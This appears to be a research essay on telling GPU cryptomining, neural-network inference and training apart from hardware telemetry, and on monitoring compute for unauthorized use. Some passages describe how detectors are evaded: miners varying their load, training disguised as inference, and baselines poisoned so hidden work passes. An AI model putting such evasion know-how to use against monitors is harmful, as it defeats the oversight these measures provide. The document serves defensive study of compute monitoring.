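- Multiprocessor activity is the share of time that the multiprocessors had work assigned, averaged over all of them. The kernel that occupied one multiprocessor in 108 would give a reading of about 1%.
- Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the tensor units, circuits for multiplying matrices, were working. Separate counters cover ordinary arithmetic on 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers.
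- Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.
- Link counters give the rate at which the GPU exchanges data with the rest of the computer and with other GPUs.

These counters can distinguish programs that look the same in nvidia-smi. Nvidia's documentation gives readings from an A100 running a test program that only multiplies matrices. The GPU was active about 97% of the time and its tensor units about 93%, while memory activity read zero.

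Ethash, the memory-bound algorithm that Ethereum used, should produce nearly the opposite pattern. Each hash requires 64 reads of 128 bytes from the dataset, or 8,192 bytes in total. The memory of an RTX 3060 graphics card delivers at most 360 billion bytes a second, which limits the card to about 44 million hashes a second. A miner will run as close to that limit as possible, so memory activity should stay near its peak while the tensor units sit idle. The links should be almost idle too, because a new block arrives only every few seconds. nvidia-smi would show a load near 100% for both the miner and the matrix program.

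Like mining, many scientific programs move a lot of data without using the tensor units. Knowing whether a program calculates with integers, as hash functions do, or with floating-point numbers, as simulations do, would help tell them apart, but Nvidia's counter for 32-bit arithmetic combines the two. The multiprocessor activity reading doesn't help much either, because it counts a multiprocessor as active even when all its threads are waiting for data.

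DCGM reports averages, once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. This is far too slow to capture the magnetic rhythm that MagTracer detected. On a GTX 1080 Ti, the miner finished about 1,473 batches of hashes a second, so even a 100-millisecond DCGM reading would average about 147 batches together. A detector based on DCGM therefore has to rely on average levels and slow changes.

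The counters also don't identify which program is running, because they measure the activity of a whole GPU or of one partition of it. If only one process is using the GPU, the process list in nvidia-smi gives its name. If a training program and a miner share the GPU, the counters show only their combined activity. Nvidia recommends switching to a developer profiling tool to find the code responsible, but that tool may need the same counters. If it does, the operator has to pause DCGM's collection, which leaves blank readings for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors. A detector that treated those blanks as zeros would mistake busy GPUs for idle ones.

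Like ordinary processors, GPUs can't always measure everything at once. On Nvidia's T4, for example, DCGM can record tensor activity and 32-bit arithmetic together but has to alternate between tensor activity and 16-bit arithmetic. Requesting readings too often while it alternates causes some of them to come back as zero. A developer who wants one detector for a cluster with several GPU models would have to check which measurements each model can take together.

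### How Nvidia's Morpheus example works

Nvidia's published mining classifier uses none of these hardware counters. It is part of Morpheus, the company's framework for finding security threats in large streams of data, and Nvidia's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* explains how to run it. The input is a log of GPU readings taken at regular intervals, much like the output of nvidia-smi, with 176 columns per record. The software then works as follows:

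1. It splits the log into records, one for each timestamp.
2. It selects 18 of the 176 columns.
3. It sends the 18 values to a trained model, which returns the probability that the GPU is mining.
4. It marks the record "true" if the probability exceeds 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

Only nine of the 18 columns are live readings: memory used, memory free, GPU load, memory load, temperature, power draw and three current clock speeds. The other nine are temperature limits, clock settings and maximum clock speeds, which rarely change on a given card. The example's printed configuration lists 29 columns, including memory temperature and traffic to the rest of the computer, but the documented run loads only these 18.

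The fixed values can help the classifier interpret the live ones. For example, a draw of 150 watts is close to the maximum for an RTX 3060 but less than half the maximum for an RTX 3090. But if most of the mining records in the training data came from one model of GPU, the classifier could learn to recognize that GPU instead of mining. Nvidia doesn't specify in the example which GPUs it used for training.

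The model consists of boosted decision trees. Unlike a random forest, boosting trains the trees one after another, so that each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree contributes a score s, and the model converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ))

In a model with only three trees, the first might add 0.8 because the memory load was high, the second might add 0.9 because the power draw was high, and the third might subtract 0.3 because little memory was in use. The total would be 1.4, which gives a probability of about 80%.

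The classifier labels each record separately, so it can't use the steadiness that distinguishes mining. A developer could fix this by adding columns for the average and the variation over the past minute.

In Nvidia's demonstration, the software processed 1,242 records at about 1,860 a second, enough for about 1,860 GPUs each reporting once a second. The output changes from "false" to "true" partway through a log that Nvidia knows contains mining. Nvidia gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate in the example, so it shows that the software runs but not how often it is right. Nvidia acknowledges that mining is difficult to detect because it resembles valid workloads.

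Nvidia's *Morpheus Models* calls the classifier "an example" and describes its task as separating mining and GPU malware from normal work, such as training neural networks. The model has only two possible labels, so it must assign one of them to every unfamiliar program. It could label a new kind of simulation as mining just because the simulation looks more like a miner than like neural-network training.

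Nvidia has gone further than this example by connecting Morpheus to UFM Cyber-AI, a product for monitoring data-centre networks. Nvidia's installation instructions include enabling the collection of GPU counters and copying over a model file whose name contains "random_forest", "crypto" and "resnet". ResNet is a neural network for recognizing images, so Nvidia may have trained this model to tell mining apart from ResNet. If ResNet was the only legitimate program in the training data, the model could be unreliable on a cluster that runs anything else.

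### Why a score above 50% may mean very little

Morpheus raises an alarm at a probability of 50%, but that figure is only meaningful if mining is as common in the cluster as it was in the training data. Suppose half of the training records came from mining, while only one GPU in 1,000 is mining in the cluster. An operator can correct for this by dividing the odds of mining that the model reports by 999:

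| Probability from the model | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

A record that only just triggers the alarm would therefore have a one in 1,000 chance of coming from a miner, the same as for a GPU picked at random. The operator could raise the threshold to 99.9% or more, but this correction depends on the model's probabilities having been accurate on data like its training data. The operator would need a lot of test data to check whether the model's 99.9% predictions are wrong once in 1,000 times or once in 50.

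### What independent tests have found

Researchers outside Nvidia have measured how well the basic readings detect mining. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023), Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth first used CPU performance counters, which detected CPU mining with 96% accuracy but were not enough to detect GPU mining. After adding the GPU's fan speed, temperature, power, load and memory utilization, they detected 99.86% of GPU miners, according to Tanana's *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024).

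Tanana objects that fan speed and temperature are largely redundant, and that temperature also depends on the room and the hardware. A classifier trained in one laboratory might therefore do worse in a warmer server room.

Tanana's own detector relies on fewer readings and, unlike the Morpheus example, measures how much the load varies. To develop it, Tanana ran three configurations of the mining program XMRig on a desktop with a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, along with the 3D program Blender, the game Elden Ring and FurMark, a benchmark that puts the GPU under heavy load. The miners differed from the other programs in three ways:

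- They used at least 85% of the GPU's processing time.
- They filled at least 96% of its memory, while the legitimate programs averaged less than 79%.
- Their load had a standard deviation below 3.1 percentage points, compared with at least 4.7 for Blender and Elden Ring. FurMark was as steady as the miners, but its memory readings gave it away.

If the miners were running RandomX, its scratchpads would explain the full memory. Each hash in progress needs its own 2 MiB scratchpad, and a 12-gigabyte card has room for about 5,000 of them after loading the dataset. Ethash needs only one shared dataset, which may leave much of a large card's memory free, so a rule that requires nearly full memory could miss an Ethash miner.

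Tanana then tested the detector on ten more XMRig configurations and five other legitimate programs. It caught eight of the ten miners and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, the benchmark PassMark. It ignored the 3D program Maya, the game Baldur's Gate 3, a YouTube video and another benchmark. Because the test included so few programs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 44% to 97% for recall and from about 1% to 72% for the false-positive rate. Tanana also used ordinary mining software instead of live malware, which may hide its activity in other ways.

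The two miners that evaded detection kept varying their load between 60% and 90%. If their load averaged 75%, compared with 92% for an ordinary miner, and earnings fell in proportion, they lost about 18% of their income. Miners lose much more, 80 to 85%, by running RandomX in light mode.

Tanana suggests adjusting the thresholds to catch such miners, but this could be difficult. A load that varies evenly between 60% and 90% has a standard deviation of about 8.7 percentage points, well above the 4.7 that Tanana measured for legitimate software. A limit high enough to catch the disguised miners would no longer rule out that software, so the detector would have to depend mostly on memory use. Tanana also leaves open whether the detector could find a miner that shares the GPU with a game or an AI training program.

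### The RTX 3060's hash-rate limiter

Nvidia took a much narrower approach for its gaming cards. In early 2021, demand from miners made it hard for gamers to buy new graphics cards. That February, Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver of the new GeForce RTX 3060 would check for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and reduce the hash rate by around 50%. By the estimate above, this would lower the card's maximum from about 44 million hashes a second to 22 million. At the same time, Nvidia steered professional miners towards a new, separate line of processors.

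Security software is designed to detect unauthorized mining. The limiter also applied to people mining on their own cards, so it didn't need a way to distinguish authorized mining from unauthorized mining.

Wuebbling didn't name the attributes or give an error rate. The driver may have had better information than a detector that only reads telemetry. Programs reach the GPU through the driver, so the driver could in principle examine their code as well as their effect on the hardware.

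The limiter did not slow the mining of other currencies. Before the card went on sale, a YouTuber called CryptoLeo mined several of them on an early sample, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. Two of them earned about $6.50 a day, enough to pay back the official price of $329 in 51 days. In March, Smith (2021) estimated in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that an unrestricted card could make around $5 a day. The two estimates come from different weeks, and cryptocurrency prices change quickly, but they suggest that miners could avoid the limiter without losing much money.

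Within three weeks of the launch, Nvidia released a driver for developers and Windows testers that lifted even the Ethereum limit in some configurations. Two German technology websites discovered the mistake. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but as Smith points out, it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. The mistake did less damage than it might have, because the driver was for Windows and industrial miners prefer Linux.

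Nvidia nevertheless extended the limiter to other cards in the same series in May and June 2021. The limiter mainly targeted Ethereum mining, which ended the following year.

### Recognizing one algorithm or classifying behaviour

To recognize Ethash, as the limiter does, a developer mainly needs an accurate description of the algorithm, which is public. Classifying general behaviour, as the Morpheus classifier does, also requires examples of the legitimate work that GPUs do, and training data can't cover all of it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia couldn't easily limit all mining because machine learning, cryptography and some graphics work can look like mining too.

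The narrow approach should therefore produce fewer false alarms, but it fails completely when the miner changes coins. Suppose 20 of a cluster's 10,000 GPUs are secretly mining. A recognizer detects 95% of miners that use one known algorithm and flags 0.01% of clean GPUs. A general classifier detects 80% of all miners and flags 1% of clean GPUs. (These rates are invented.)

| What the 20 GPUs are mining | Recognizer | General classifier |
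|---|---|---|
| All use the known algorithm | 19 correct alarms, 1 false | 16 correct alarms, 100 false |
| All use a different algorithm | 0 correct alarms, 1 false | 16 correct alarms, 100 false |

The second row describes a favorable case for the classifier, in which a new algorithm is assumed to look as much like mining as the old one did. If the new algorithm used the GPU's memory and arithmetic units in different proportions, the classifier might miss it as well.

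The miner chooses which coin to mine, and therefore which row applies. Switching to a less profitable coin may make mining pointless for someone who has bought a card and pays for electricity, so even a narrow limiter can discourage them. An intruder pays for neither, so almost any coin is profitable. A narrow limiter therefore deters cryptojackers less than the buyers Nvidia had in mind.

The two designs also suit different responses. The limiter slows a program down automatically, so a false positive could double the running time of a legitimate calculation, and the user might never find out why. Only a very precise detector should act without human review. A general classifier is better suited to listing GPUs for someone to investigate, starting with the process names that nvidia-smi provides.

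## Can the same readings show that a chip is running a neural network?

Nearly all neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Modern GPUs have special circuits for this and counters that track it, so a detector can look for that activity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether workloads can be reliably classified as training, inference or unrelated to AI. Researchers have since built classifiers that do this well under test conditions, but their results provide little evidence about whether inference can be distinguished from mining.

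### Prefill and decode

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores its knowledge in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which stay fixed during inference. Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a cache and reads them again for each new token, so it doesn't have to recompute them.

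Prefill and decode use the same weights and mostly the same matrix multiplications. In prefill, the GPU can read a weight from memory once and use it for every token in the prompt, whereas in decode for a single user, it has to read the weight again for each token. Prefill should therefore keep the tensor units (the matrix circuits) busy, while decode should be limited by how fast the GPU can read memory.

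This split is specific to models that generate text token by token. An image-recognition network processes each image in a single pass, so its readings should look more like prefill.

### What an eight-billion-parameter model demands

A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. A GPU whose memory delivers 2 TB a second, about as fast as an Nvidia A100's, takes 8 milliseconds to read all the weights, so decode for one user can't exceed 125 tokens a second.

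Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations in total, so 125 tokens require 2 trillion. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 teraflops), according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Decode for one user therefore uses all of the chip's memory bandwidth but less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

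For a 2,000-token prompt, prefill requires 32 trillion operations, which take at least a tenth of a second. Reading the weights still takes only 8 milliseconds, so arithmetic is now the bottleneck, taking about 13 times as long. For a 500-token answer, a monitor that samples fast enough would record a tenth of a second of intense tensor activity, followed by at least four seconds of memory traffic.

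These figures change a lot with the model. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces them to 4 GB and raises the limit to 500 tokens a second. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. One of the models tested in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. At 16 bits, its weights fill 61 GB of memory, but the chip reads less than 7 GB of them per token, so how much memory a model occupies is a poor guide to its memory traffic.

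### Serving many users together

A company with many users processes their requests in batches, so that it only has to read the weights once per step for the whole batch. Each request still needs its own cache. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, or 0.26 GB for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. The limits for the same GPU are then:

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second | Arithmetic capacity used |
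|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | 123 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 18.1 GB | 884 | 4.5% |
| 64 | 32.8 GB | 3,900 | 20% |
| 200 | 68.4 GB | 5,850 | 30% |

(The last column leaves out the calculations on the cache itself.)

In every row, memory traffic is near its limit and nvidia-smi would show a load close to 100%, but tensor activity could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. A detector trained on one busy commercial server might therefore fail to recognize the same model answering a single user.

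The two phases also overlap on busy servers, because new prompts arrive while earlier requests are still in decode. But *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) mentions serving systems that separate the phases. If an operator runs prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another, a monitor on any single GPU would record only one phase.

### What the counters show in practice

Wang and colleagues' measurements broadly confirm the theory. They ran Llama 3 8B on an A100 and recorded why the GPU's threads were waiting. In prefill, busy arithmetic units caused about 37% of the waiting in the large matrix multiplications. In decode, that share fell to 3 or 4%, and memory became the main cause.

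In the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, the GPU performed about 95 operations per byte read from memory in prefill and about 8 in decode. The calculation for one user gives one operation per byte in decode, but the chat test used 16 prompts, so batching probably explains the higher figure. An A100 needs about 156 operations per byte (312 trillion operations per second divided by 2 trillion bytes per second) to keep its tensor units fully occupied. Even prefill fell short of that in these layers, so a prompt's arrival won't necessarily push tensor activity near 100%.

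*WattsOnAI* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded tensor activity directly while Llama 2 7B ran on an Nvidia A800. Tensor activity often stayed low during decode, as the theory predicts.

Another way to check whether decode is memory-bound is to slow the processor but not the memory. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic, 2025) reports this test on five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, run on an RTX PRO 6000. Reducing the processor's clock from 2,842 to 180 MHz changed the average decode time by less than 1%. Decode took 89% of the total time with one request and 77% with eight.

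Their result for prefill is odd, though. Prefill slowed by only 7 to 26% on average, but a phase limited by arithmetic should have become many times slower at a sixteenth of the clock speed. Perhaps delays outside the GPU determined how long prefill took, or the clock didn't fall that far. Either explanation would also weaken the evidence about decode, so the waiting times that Wang and colleagues recorded are more convincing.

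### Does prefill draw more power than decode?

Huang and colleagues found that peak power was nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode. The GPU's clock was also lower and less steady during prefill. The jump in power would be a useful sign for a detector, since a miner's power draw shouldn't jump when someone sends a prompt.

*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models drew almost the same average power when giving long answers as when giving short ones. The researchers ran two small models that answer questions about images on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer for robots and similar devices. One prompt produced a description of about 400 tokens, so decode took most of the time, and the other produced a single word, with hardly any decoding. The first model averaged 14.6 watts for the long answers and 14.8 for the short ones, and the second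 averaged 14.1 and 14.4.

Two features of Zhan and colleagues' experiment could explain why the results differ. They measured averages over whole runs, which hide short peaks. If prefill lasts 0.2 seconds and draws 90 watts more than a 10-second decode phase, it raises the average by less than 2 watts. Averaging can't explain the result for one-word answers, where there was little decoding to dilute the peak. But they had also locked the clocks and set the computer to its 15-watt mode. Both prompts brought it close to 15 watts, so prefill had little room to draw more power, and far less than it would have on an A800 in a server.

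Measurements on other server GPUs support the view that prefill draws more power. Ruf and Detyniecki ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B on an A100 and found that its power levelled off at 280 to 310 watts during prefill for prompts above about 16,000 tokens. They also cite *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested models of up to 405 billion parameters on H100 GPUs, as finding that prefill can raise a GPU's power draw up to threefold.

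The peaks are short, however. A tenth-of-a-second prefill that draws an extra 90 watts adds only 9 watts to a one-second average, and a monitor that takes one instantaneous reading a second would miss nine in ten such peaks. Total energy doesn't help detect them either. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens and kept the answer at 256 tokens, the energy used stayed at about 440 joules, while each additional output token added about 1.7 joules.

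A faster sensor would pick up more detail. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus et al., 2026) reports that language-model inference, unlike traditional workloads, has a regular structure that creates large swings in power. During decode, the GPU goes through the same layers for every token, 125 times a second in the example above. This repetition resembles the rhythm that MagTracer used to detect miners. But the rhythm of inference would drift much more than a miner's, because the number of tokens per second depends on the model, the batch and the length of the conversation.

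Different kinds of work also have overlapping power patterns. *Minos* (2026) sorts GPU programs by how sharply their power spikes. Across batches of 1, 8 and 32 requests, it puts Llama 3.1 8B inference in either a low-spike or a high-spike class. Its "mixed" class includes some Llama 2 inference, along with Llama 2 training and LSMS, a scientific program. Kimpson and colleagues explain that very different workloads can draw exactly the same power because the energy per operation depends on the numbers the chip is handling, their format and where they are stored.

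### Inference next to other heavy work

The following comparison combines these measurements with what the algorithms require. All of these programs can produce a GPU load near 100%.

| Work | Tensor units | Memory traffic | Memory occupied | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Busy | Moderate | Weights and cache | Short bursts |
| Decode, one user | Nearly idle | Near the limit | Weights and a small cache | Stops between answers |
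| Decode, large batch | Partly busy | Near the limit | Weights and a large cache | Follows the number of users |
| Ethash mining | Idle | Near the limit | One large dataset | Constant for days |
| Training | Busy | High during weight updates | Weights and several times as much working data | Regular steps |
| Rendering | Mostly idle | Varies | The scene | Changes with the scene |
| Scientific computing | Varies | Varies | Varies | Often regular steps |

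The hardest pair to tell apart is Ethash mining and decode for one user. Both saturate memory bandwidth and leave most of the arithmetic capacity unused, so their load and memory activity could be almost identical and their power draw similar.

Tensor-unit activity is the obvious way to distinguish a neural network from mining. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite analyses in which more than 90% of a language model's floating-point operations are matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on tensor units. Ordinary proof of work isn't suited to those units. However, the signal is weakest when a model serves a single user, which is when it would be most useful for detection. The tensor units then do so little work that their activity could round to zero, and the software may use the ordinary arithmetic units for some of the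 work. Monfared and colleagues also designed a puzzle similar to proof of work that consists of matrix multiplications. If a popular coin adopted such a puzzle, mining it would keep the tensor units busy too.

Memory use can help distinguish a neural network from a miner if the amount is unusual for mining. An Ethash miner's dataset is only a few gigabytes, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Such a model is usually split across several GPUs that must constantly exchange data, which miners don't need to do. But a small 4-bit model takes up about as much memory as a mining dataset, and serving software that reserves cache space in advance could fill a GPU as completely as the XMRig miners did in Tanana's test.

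The remaining clue is the pattern of activity over time, which may be the best one for detecting a chatbot. When someone sends a prompt, the GPU works for a few seconds and then sits idle while the person reads the answer, whereas mining runs without pauses. This clue disappears if the model is processing a large batch of stored documents, because the next request is always ready.

Training also uses the tensor units, so average readings often do not distinguish it from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 configurations of inference and similar forward-only work on an H100. In 101 of them, the number of operations per byte fell within the range they had measured for training. Prefill was one of the closest matches, while decode stayed memory-bound.

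The order of events is more informative. In each step of training, the model processes some data (the forward pass), works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the clearest sign of training. It depends on memory speed and usually shows up as a brief, deep dip in power.

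Scientific computing is harder to describe because it covers so many programs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses hardware counters to divide jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer into compute-bound and memory-bound ones, the same division that separates prefill from decode. Heavy use of 64-bit arithmetic would point to science, since language models use lower-precision numbers. A simulation that uses the tensor units, or one that streams 32-bit data through memory, would be much easier to mistake for inference. Rendering should be easier to recognize if it doesn't use the tensor units, but some renderers clean up their images with neural networks, so part of their work is inference.

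### Classifiers tested on inference

Rahman and Tajdari ran the broadest test. They used nine basic readings, including load, memory use, power, temperature and clock speeds, taken once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The collection contained 1,404 runs:

- 867 of training, about half of them disguised as something else;
- 352 of inference, including 264 with language models, 49 of image classification and 39 of other kinds such as speech recognition and image generation;
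- 185 of other work, including 65 scientific runs, 36 of mining, 36 of rendering or video processing and 34 with the GPU idle.

They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as averages, variation and how closely the readings repeated. They then used a random forest to detect whether the GPU was training a model. Its accuracy was 98.2%, with a precision of 97.4%, a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.1%.

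These are good results for detecting training, but they don't show how well the classifier detects inference, because it counts both inference and mining as "not training." It could have confused all 36 mining runs with inference, and its accuracy would still have been 98.2%.

Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-stage version that comes closer to what an inference detector would need. The first stage decides whether the work is machine learning, and the second decides whether it is training. They don't give an error rate for the first stage or for telling inference from mining. They say the first stage relies heavily on memory use, power and sustained tensor activity. The nine readings don't include a tensor counter, so power and load presumably stand in for it. Power is a weak substitute during one-user decode, because decode for a single user barely uses the tensor units.

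The classifier worked well on new hardware, whereas mining profiles recorded with CPU counters were useless on a different Intel processor. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% every time. But the other eight GPUs had probably run many of the same programs, so this test is better evidence that the classifier can handle an unfamiliar chip than an unfamiliar program. Training on a single GPU model was much less reliable, and accuracy often fell below 50% when a classifier trained on a consumer card was tested on a data-centre GPU.

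Gargiulo and Kulp treated inference as a separate category. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 17 language models, in training and in inference, and 25 other workloads. A random forest sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy and an average F1 score of 95.5% across the three categories. Always guessing "training", the largest category, would have been right about 55% of the time. Each test used language models that the classifier had not been trained on.

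The test was fairly demanding because the non-AI workloads included plain matrix multiplication and operations that neural networks use, but they didn't include mining or rendering. The inference runs consisted only of prefill-like passes repeated without a break. They left out decode, the phase that takes up most of the time in a typical conversation and looks most like memory-bound mining.

Accuracy was still 94.6% at a lower rate of about 38,000 readings a second. MagTracer's $3 sensor takes readings at almost the same rate, so a cheap sensor might be able to detect both miners and neural networks.

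Both teams also tested ways an operator could disguise training as inference, and found that mixing small weight updates into a lot of real inference was the hardest to detect.

*Wave* (2026) uses GPU counters to check whether a model is as large as its operator claims. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, but collecting the counters makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long to run. This slowdown rules out constant monitoring.

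*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes two attacks that show inference leaves detailed traces. Energon reads a GPU's power and temperature without administrator rights and works out which family of language model is running. GhostAccess uses traces in the CPU's cache to recognize other customers' machine-learning workloads on the same machine, with an accuracy above 99%. But an attack that picks the right model from a list of known ones can be very accurate without having to rule out a miner or a physics simulation. After Energon, Nvidia recommended turning telemetry off on GPUs that several customers share and in confidential computing, so the readings may be unavailable in some of the places where they would be useful for monitoring.

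None of these tests gives an error rate for distinguishing ordinary language-model inference, including decode, from mining. The evidence that they can be distinguished is indirect and comes from how the workloads behave. It is strong for prefill and large batches, which clearly use the tensor units, but weaker for a small model serving a single user. Rahman and Tajdari already have recordings of both kinds of work, so they could probably answer much of the question by publishing a separate score for each category. They would still need to add recordings of servers with many simultaneous users, which they list as a gap in their data.

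### Ordinary processors, TPUs and laptop neural processors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Nvidia's GPUs. For other chips, the same reasoning applies, but there are hardly any tests.

An ordinary processor running a language model also has to read the weights for every token. If a desktop's memory delivers 80 GB a second, the 16 GB model can produce at most 5 tokens a second, and its 4-bit version at most 20. The processor's performance counters should easily distinguish this from RandomX. Each 64-byte fetch from memory brings in 32 16-bit weights, which a modern processor can handle with a few instructions because each instruction works on many numbers at once. RandomX executes 256 instructions per fetch and keeps changing the rounding mode, which inference does not need. However, processors load data that is read in order, such as weights, in advance, so the cache-miss counter may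 undercount the traffic.

Gangwal and colleagues' classifier almost never confused mining with ordinary tasks, which included a machine-learning program. This mildly supports the idea that mining and machine learning look different, but it doesn't show that counters could distinguish a language model from other programs that stream through large amounts of data, such as databases or simulations.

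Small devices may also need their own profiles. Wang and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a Jetson AGX Orin as well, and found that memory limited the feed-forward layers even during prefill, because the device has much slower memory and less cache than an A100. The contrast between prefill and decode is therefore smaller on the Orin, and a detector tuned to a burst of arithmetic followed by memory traffic could miss inference on it.

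Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test Google's TPUs, Amazon's AI chips, or GPUs from AMD or Huawei. A TPU is built for neural networks and is a poor choice for mining, so sustained activity on one suggests that a network is running. Telling inference from training would be harder, and a detector would need recordings from TPUs to do it because their counters and power patterns differ from Nvidia's.

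Much the same is true of the neural processing units in laptops. Activity on one is good evidence of inference, but the inference is often harmless, such as blurring the background in a video call. It could also come from security software such as Intel's threat detection. An idle neural processor is only weak evidence that no inference is happening, because a language model can run on the laptop's CPU or graphics processor instead.

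## Could a monitor tell unauthorized inference from authorized inference?

Hardware readings show what a chip is doing, but not whether anyone authorized it. That rarely matters for mining, because almost nobody is allowed to mine on an office computer.

Employees, however, now routinely use inference to transcribe meetings, search documents and write code, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that small, efficient models now run on consumer hardware. Consider a hypothetical company with 10,000 computers, where 2,000 run a language model with permission and 20 run one without. A perfect inference detector would raise 2,020 alarms, of which about 1% would be for misuse. If 20 computers were secretly mining cryptocurrency and none were mining with permission, a perfect mining detector would raise 20 alarms, all for misuse.

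Getting better at recognizing inference won't help a monitor tell whether that inference is authorized, because the chip multiplies the same matrices whoever sent the prompt. To tell the difference, the monitor needs information from outside the hardware telemetry.

### What a monitor needs besides readings

A monitor needs a list of permitted jobs, a way to link each GPU's activity to a process, a user and a job, and a baseline of each machine's normal behaviour.

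On a shared cluster, much of the list already exists. Users submit their jobs to a scheduler, a program that assigns GPUs and records who got which one and when. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* analysed GPU counters job by job on a working supercomputer, so linking the two is practical. For a single GPU, it could go like this:

1. The counters show 40 minutes of tensor activity on GPU 3 of machine 12, starting at 2:10 a.m.
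2. The scheduler's records show which job had that GPU at the time, and who submitted it.
3. The driver lists the processes using the GPU, and the operating system shows which account started each one.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if nobody had booked the GPU, if a process belongs to someone else, or if the activity doesn't fit the kind of work the user declared.

Operators have to build this link themselves, even if they buy a monitoring service. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data its Fleet Intelligence service collects from each machine, including the hostname, network addresses, GPU serial numbers, power draw and tensor activity, but not the process, user or job. Dividing a GPU among several virtual machines makes the link harder to build because virtualization hides low-level readings and can prevent an observer from attributing the activity to anyone, according to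 Monfared and colleagues. Most desktops have no scheduler, so their owner would need a list of approved programs and users instead.

A matching record doesn't prove that a job was authorized. If an intruder submits a job from a stolen account, all the records will look correct.

### Learning what is normal for one machine

The closest test of a baseline comes from research on verifying AI agreements, where an inspector checks that a GPU runs only the work its operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, with a small model of 168 million parameters.

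Kimpson trained an isolation forest only on the declared work. This detector repeatedly splits the data at random and treats readings that end up alone after a few splits as unusual. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the five-second windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. The detector raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were unusual.

The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was active for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

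An alarm from this detector means "undeclared", which is closer to "unauthorized" than a label such as "training" would be. It also puts a heavy burden on the baseline:

- A baseline taken from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run.
- When Kimpson left prefill out of the baseline, the detector flagged all of it, although prefill was permitted.
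- When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the detector completely missed the best-hidden training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The last result suggests that a monitor installed on a machine an intruder is already using could learn to accept the intruder's work as normal. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with forbidden work, but the test has to resemble what an intruder would do. With those 18 windows added, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test that used only undisguised training would have missed the problem.

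All the hidden work in these tests was training. How well a baseline exposes unauthorized inference depends on what the machine normally does.

### An idle GPU that becomes busy

If nobody has booked a GPU, any sustained activity on it is suspicious, so the monitor doesn't need to recognize inference. Kimpson's measurements suggest that activity is easy to distinguish from idleness. A detector with only decode as its baseline was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

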